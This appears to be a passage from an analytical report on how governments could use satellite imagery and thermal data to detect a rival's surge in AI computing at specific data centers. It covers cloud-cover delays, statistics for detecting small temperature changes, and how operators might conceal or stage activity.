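Reviews reduce the number of false alarms, but they also discard some real warnings. For example, the first analyst might dismiss 90% of the false alarms and the second might dismiss 80% of the rest, so about four a year would reach the government. Suppose the software flags half of all real dashes and each analyst passes on 90% of the ones they see. The government would then learn of only about 40% of real dashes. If one dash a year started somewhere among the 50 sites, only about one report in ten would be right.

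Real alarms also come in groups, which can help an analyst identify the cause. A heat wave will make every company's sites in a region run hotter on the same days. A dash by one developer might instead affect several of its own sites at once, including some in different weather, while its competitors' sites stay normal. That pattern would be much better evidence of a dash than a single warm building, though it would be less clear at sites where a cloud company rents chips to several AI developers.

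### When the rival is trying to mislead

The examples so far have assumed that the site's operator doesn't care who is watching. An operator who does care can make an analyst's judgment less reliable by hiding signs of a dash, or by staging activity that resembles one during ordinary operation.

Staged activity is the less obvious problem. If a developer regularly ran its chips harder for no urgent reason, the rise in heat might appear in 45% of ordinary periods instead of 25%. With the other assumptions unchanged, seeing it would then raise the probability from 2% to only 2.2%. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since most companies want to keep expensive chips busy. A state could also stage activity at one site to draw attention away from another, or to embarrass a rival by provoking a false alarm.

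Concealment can itself draw attention. New covers over an equipment yard, or work that always stops when a satellite is due, may be rarer than the activity they hide. An analyst who notices them has evidence that the operator is hiding something, though the operator might only be protecting trade secrets from competitors. The Indian effort succeeded partly because the site continued to look ordinary.

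A second piece of evidence is more useful against deception if the same trick couldn't have fooled both. Looking at the same image again doesn't help much, because every analyst sees the same misleading scene. An image taken at an unexpected hour guards against an operator who knows the usual schedule, and radar or thermal images may reveal what a cover hides from a camera. Non-satellite sources are better still, including electricity data, equipment orders, job postings, intercepted messages and people who work at the company. Faking all of them consistently for six weeks would be difficult, and the attempt might leak.

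Even honest sources can disagree. Epoch AI has six sources on the capacity of the Abilene campus, drawn from direct reports, cooling equipment and chips. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Several of those sources exist because American companies publish a lot about their sites. In a secretive country, there may be only two sources, and one may be the government the analyst is watching.

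Confronting a rival with satellite evidence can also make its later activity harder to detect. The American protest of 1995 apparently worked, but India may have learned from it what to hide three years later. A government that shows a rival detailed images of the rival's data centers takes the same risk. It could describe the finding without showing the images, but then its allies and the rival would have less reason to believe it.

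## Calculating the total delay for a given site

An analyst can judge even ambiguous evidence in a day or two. For most changes, collecting enough clear images takes longer. The time needed depends on the local weather, how often the satellite passes, and how large the change is compared with the site's normal variation.

### The wait for one clear image

Suppose each pass has the same chance, *p*, of a clear view, and the weather on one pass has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* passes in a row are all cloudy is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives two useful formulas:

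*average wait = 1 ÷ p passes*

*wait that is long enough 95% of the time = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) passes, rounded up*

If 60% of passes are clear, the average wait is 1.7 passes, and 4 passes are enough 95% of the time. If only 30% are clear, the figures rise to 3.3 and 9. Multiplying the number of passes by the revisit interval gives the wait in days. This slightly overstates the wait, because the first pass comes, on average, half an interval after the change.

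*Requirements for a global lidar system* uses the same formula to plan satellites that carry lasers, which clouds also block. It puts average cloud cover over land at 54.4% by day and 56.4% at night, so a thermal satellite that passes at midnight loses about as many images to cloud as a camera that passes in the morning.

Other records give different figures for global cloud cover. The same paper mentions an estimate of 66%, while *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data* found an average of 41% in Landsat 8's daytime images from 2018. The 95% wait would be 4 passes at 41%, 5 at the laser figure and 8 at 66%. *Satellite coverage assessment considering cloud cover* (McGrath, 2023) compared a similar method with Sentinel-2's actual record. The method could predict the long-term average time between cloud-free images, but the results depended on the choice of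 cloud model.

Clouds are also more likely to block a satellite's view when it looks at a site from an angle, because its line of sight passes through more of the cloud layer, according to IDA (2019), a research organization that advises the American government. At a tilt of 45 degrees, the path through the layer is about 1.4 times as long as it is from directly above. If small clouds are scattered at random, this lowers a 60% chance of a clear view to about 49%. A satellite that tilts farther gets more opportunities to photograph a site, but the extra ones are slightly less likely to give a clear view.

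### Why runs of cloudy days make it worse

Real weather comes in spells. *Prospects of long-time-series observations from Dome C for transit search* (2008), a study of telescope sites, uses a simple model in which clear and cloudy spells alternate:

*average cloudy spell = average clear spell × (1 − p) ÷ p*

If 30% of days are clear and each day is independent of the last, clear spells average 1.4 days and cloudy ones 3.3. If clear spells last twice as long, cloudy spells must also double, to 6.7 days, for 30% of days to stay clear. The average wait for a daily satellite then rises from 3.3 passes to 5.7, and the wait needed for a 95% chance of a clear view doubles from 9 passes to 18. The waits grow because a change that happens on a cloudy day is now likely to be followed by several more cloudy days.

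*Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics* (Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues, 2023) measured the gaps between clear views in Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. A typical place in the tropics had 49 clear views in 2021, about one a week. If those views had fallen at random, the longest gap would have been about a month. But in the parts of Asia where deforestation is concentrated, the longest gap averaged about 100 days, and in Oceania about 120. Some of these areas are cloudier than the typical place, but a rainy season also clusters the cloudy days.

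Runs of cloud matter less to a satellite that passes less often. In the example with longer spells, the correlation between two days' weather halves with each day between them. Cloud on one pass therefore makes cloud more likely on a pass the next day, but has little effect on a pass three days later.

### Three sites with different skies

Horinger is near the city of Hohhot in dry Inner Mongolia. Gui'an is a development zone beside Guiyang, in the southern Chinese province of Guizhou, where Huawei and Tencent have built data centers. Abilene, in Texas, has a climate between those of the other two.

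The table shows the share of time with a clear sky in each season and, in brackets, the 95% wait in passes. The Chinese figures are the share of possible sunshine at Hohhot and Guiyang in the China Meteorological Administration's averages for 1991–2020. The Texas figures are 100% minus the cloud cover in *Abilene, Texas climate*, which comes from a NASA model. The hours of daylight follow from each site's latitude.

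| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Daylight, midwinter to midsummer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 58% (4) | 64% (3) | 59% (4) | 60% (4) | 9.3 to 15.0 hours |
| Abilene | 48% (5) | 48% (5) | 59% (4) | 58% (4) | 10.0 to 14.3 hours |
| Gui'an | 15% (19) | 23% (12) | 28% (10) | 25% (11) | 10.5 to 13.8 hours |

January is the worst month for photographing Gui'an, because the sun shines for only 11% of the daylight hours. A satellite that photographs the site daily would then take an average of 9 days to get one clear image, and 26 days to have a 95% chance of getting one. Even Sentinel-1, the free radar service, would probably spot new equipment sooner, since its average wait is about six days over most land.

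Wu, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Probability of Acquiring Cloud-Free Imagery in China*, found the same pattern across the country, with the chance of a clear image rising from southeast to northwest. Nationally, the chance was highest in November. But November is one of the least sunny months at Hohhot, so a national average is a poor guide to a particular site.

These percentages are probably optimistic. The sun can shine through thin cloud that would still spoil an image, and weather records differ. Weather2Travel's *Hohhot weather in May 2026* gives 10 hours of sunshine in a 14-hour day, or 71%, compared with 63% in the official averages. The Abilene page also counts days with no more than 30% cloud. By that measure only 34% of winter days are clear, which would raise the 95% wait there from 5 passes to 8. The Indiana farms in the PlanetScope study had a usable image every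 3.8 days, or about one pass in three if the satellites passed every 30 hours.

Darkness adds less delay than cloud. Even in midwinter, the sun at Horinger is about 20 degrees above the horizon at ten in the morning, high enough for PlanetScope's cameras. Short days matter more for satellites that pass at varying times of day, such as BlackSky's. About 63% of their passes over Horinger would be in daylight in June, but only 39% in December.

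### How many looks a faint signal needs

One clear photograph is enough to show 50 new chillers, but a small rise in temperature may look like an ordinary warm night. The analyst then has to average several images.

Suppose readings from an unchanged site scatter around a well-known baseline by a typical amount *σ*, and a dash would shift them by *δ*. The average of *n* independent looks scatters by only *σ* ÷ √*n*. To keep false alarms to 5%, the analyst sets the alarm 1.645 of these smaller units above the baseline. To catch 90% of real changes, the shift has to reach another 1.28 units past the alarm. Adding the two gives 2.93, so:

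*number of looks = (2.93 × σ ÷ δ)²*

Detecting a shift as large as the scatter takes about 9 clear looks. Detecting a shift half as large takes about 34, because halving the shift quadruples the number of looks needed.

At an air-cooled site with fixed-speed fans, the realistic rise of 23 megawatts would warm HotSat-2's best pixels by about 1.3 °C. The errors left after correcting for the weather might be one or two degrees. If they are also 1.3 °C, the analyst needs 9 looks. That number would be about 5 with errors of 1 °C and about 20 with errors of 2 °C. If variable-speed fans hid half of the warming, the analyst would need 34 looks with errors of 1.3 °C.

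The next table converts looks into days, using each site's clear share over the whole year. HotSat-2 passes over Horinger at night about every 2.5 days. It passes over the other two sites closer to every 3 days because they are farther south, where its tracks are more widely spaced.

| | Clear share | 9 looks, one pass a day | 34 looks, one pass a day | 9 looks, HotSat-2 | 34 looks, HotSat-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
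| Horinger | 60% | 15 days | 57 days | 38 days | 142 days |
| Abilene | 53% | 17 days | 64 days | 51 days | 192 days |
| Gui'an | 23% | 39 days | 148 days | 117 days | 443 days |

A short baseline lengthens the wait because the baseline itself is uncertain. If the analyst has only 20 earlier looks from similar conditions, detecting a shift equal to the scatter takes 15 new looks instead of 9. With 8 earlier looks or fewer, no number of new ones would be enough. HotSat-2 began commercial service in June 2026, so a customer who ordered every night pass over Gui'an from the start would have about 12 clear images by early December.

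The looks also have to be independent. If half of each reading's error carries over to the next, perhaps because the same dust lies on the roof, 9 looks are only as useful as about 3 independent ones.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a government watching 50 sites, since each round of testing would produce two or three false alarms. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would take about 19 looks instead of 9.

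The analyst can finish sooner by testing after every look instead of waiting for all nine. With the same error rates, detecting a shift equal to the scatter would then take about six looks on average. Testing this way saves less time if nobody knows when the dash might have begun, because the analyst has to guard against a false alarm for every possible starting date.

### From the change to the warning

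The whole chain can now be added up for particular changes. The weather waits below are averages and treat the passes as independent.

Detecting a new row of chillers starts with a daily PlanetScope image. At Horinger, the first clear image takes 1.7 days, and delivery and screening take another day. A high-resolution satellite with one chance a day to photograph the site then takes 1.7 days to get a clear confirming image, which arrives half a day later. Analysts who know the site take about a day to compare the images, get a second opinion and write a report. The total delay is just under 6 days at Horinger, slightly over 6 at Abilene and about 11 at Gui'an.

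For a rise in load, the first delay is the wait for thermal looks. Each image arrives while the analyst is waiting for the next one, so only the last delivery adds to the total. With half a day for that delivery and a day for analysis, detecting the 23-megawatt rise at Horinger takes 39 days. The 50-megawatt rise in the earlier example would warm the best pixels by 2.7 °C, about twice the scatter. The formula gives about two looks for that rise, and a third is a sensible precaution. With three looks, the total at Horinger is 14 days.

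If the chips switch to different work at the same load, the temperature doesn't change, so no number of looks can detect the switch. The possible exception is a site whose load used to drop at night and no longer does. If the load used to fall from 130 to 120 megawatts around midnight and now stays at 130, HotSat-2's best pixels would be about half a degree warmer than before. Detecting that would take roughly 48 looks, or 200 days at Horinger.

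The last three columns of the table show whether the average warning would arrive before the end of a dash that began on the day of the change.

| Change | Horinger | Abilene | Gui'an | 3-week dash | 6-week dash | 12-week dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New row of chillers | 6 days | 6 days | 11 days | all three | all three | all three |
| Load up 50 MW | 14 days | 18 days | 41 days | Horinger, Abilene | all three, but Gui'an with 1 day left | all three |
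| Load up 23 MW | 39 days | 52 days | 119 days | none | Horinger, with 3 days left | Horinger, Abilene |
| New work, same load | no warning | no warning | no warning | none | none | none |

The chillers are even easier to catch in time than the table suggests. After they arrive, workers still have to connect them to pipes and power, which could easily take longer than 6 days, so the warning may come before the new chips can run at full power. In an unlucky case (one in 20), the warning would take 9 days at Horinger, 10 at Abilene and 22 at Gui'an. If clouds at Gui'an were as persistent as in the earlier example, the average there would be about 16 days instead of 11.

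The load figures are less certain. For the 50-megawatt rise, the chance of getting three clear looks in time to warn within three weeks is about 90% at Horinger, 71% at Abilene and 14% at Gui'an. For the 23-megawatt rise and a six-week dash, the chance of getting nine looks in time is 72% at Horinger, 19% at Abilene and practically zero at Gui'an.

The load figures also cover only the time until an analyst judges that the load has risen, which is a weaker conclusion than that a dash has begun. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to start operating around December 22, 2026, raising the site's computing power from 170 to 216 megawatts. A thermal satellite could detect that 46-megawatt rise as easily as a dash of the same size, so the analyst would still have to find out what the new chips were doing.

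### Which delay matters most

Improving one link at a time shows where money would do the most good. The table gives the average number of days saved.

| Improvement | Chillers, Horinger | Chillers, Gui'an | Load up 23 MW, Horinger | Load up 23 MW, Gui'an |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many passes | 1 | 2.5 | 19 | 59 |
| Instant delivery | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Instant analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
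| Half the thermal error | 0 | 0 | 25 | 78 |
| Radar for the confirming image | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Extra passes help a thermal satellite far more than they help a daily camera. HotSat-2 leaves two or three days between night passes, so a second satellite could cover the nights it misses, when the weather might be different. HotSat-3 could do this if SatVu spaces the two satellites well, which would cut the wait at Horinger from 39 days to about 20.

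The same clouds often block a second camera pass on the same day. *Improved Characterisation of Vegetation and Land Surface Seasonal Dynamics in Central Japan* compared Himawari-8, a geostationary weather satellite that takes an image every ten minutes, with a sensor that passes overhead about once a day. During spring growth and autumn decline, Himawari-8 got only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many days with a clear view as the other sensor. The table therefore assumes that doubling the camera passes gives 1.4 times as many clear days. Adding more Doves might help even less, since they all pass in mid-morning.

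Reducing the thermal error would help most. Most of that error comes from the weather and the viewing angle, so a more sensitive detector would hardly reduce it. A weather station near the site, or a satellite that always views the site from the same direction, would probably do more. Sharper images would also help. If a pixel fitted entirely on top of a row of chillers, it would warm by 1.8 °C instead of 1.3 °C, and the analyst would need 5 looks instead of 9, saving about 17 days at Horinger.

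Faster delivery and analysis matter mainly for the chillers. At Horinger, cloud adds an average of only 1.3 days to the delay for the chillers, so leaving an image unread from Friday evening to Monday morning adds more delay than cloud does. For the smaller load rise, instant delivery and analysis together would save only 1.5 of the 39 days.

A government can pay to avoid most of the weather delay in detecting new equipment. If it ordered a radar image of the site every day, and a second one to confirm any change, the total delay would be about two and a half days at any of the three sites. The analyst might still need a clear photograph to tell a chiller from a shipping container.

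All of these totals assume that someone orders every useful image and reads it promptly. Epoch AI's public record of Horinger shows that the delay can be longer when this doesn't happen. On March 5, 2026, a crane still stood over Building 4, and staff didn't think the building was operating at full capacity. The next conclusive image, from May 12, had colored fans and parked cars showing that the building was running, which raised Epoch AI's estimate for the site from 42 to 87 megawatts. The images therefore show only that the 45-megawatt increase happened sometime within 68 days, which is longer than a six-week dash. Judging by the usual spring sunshine, about 43 of those days had clear skies.
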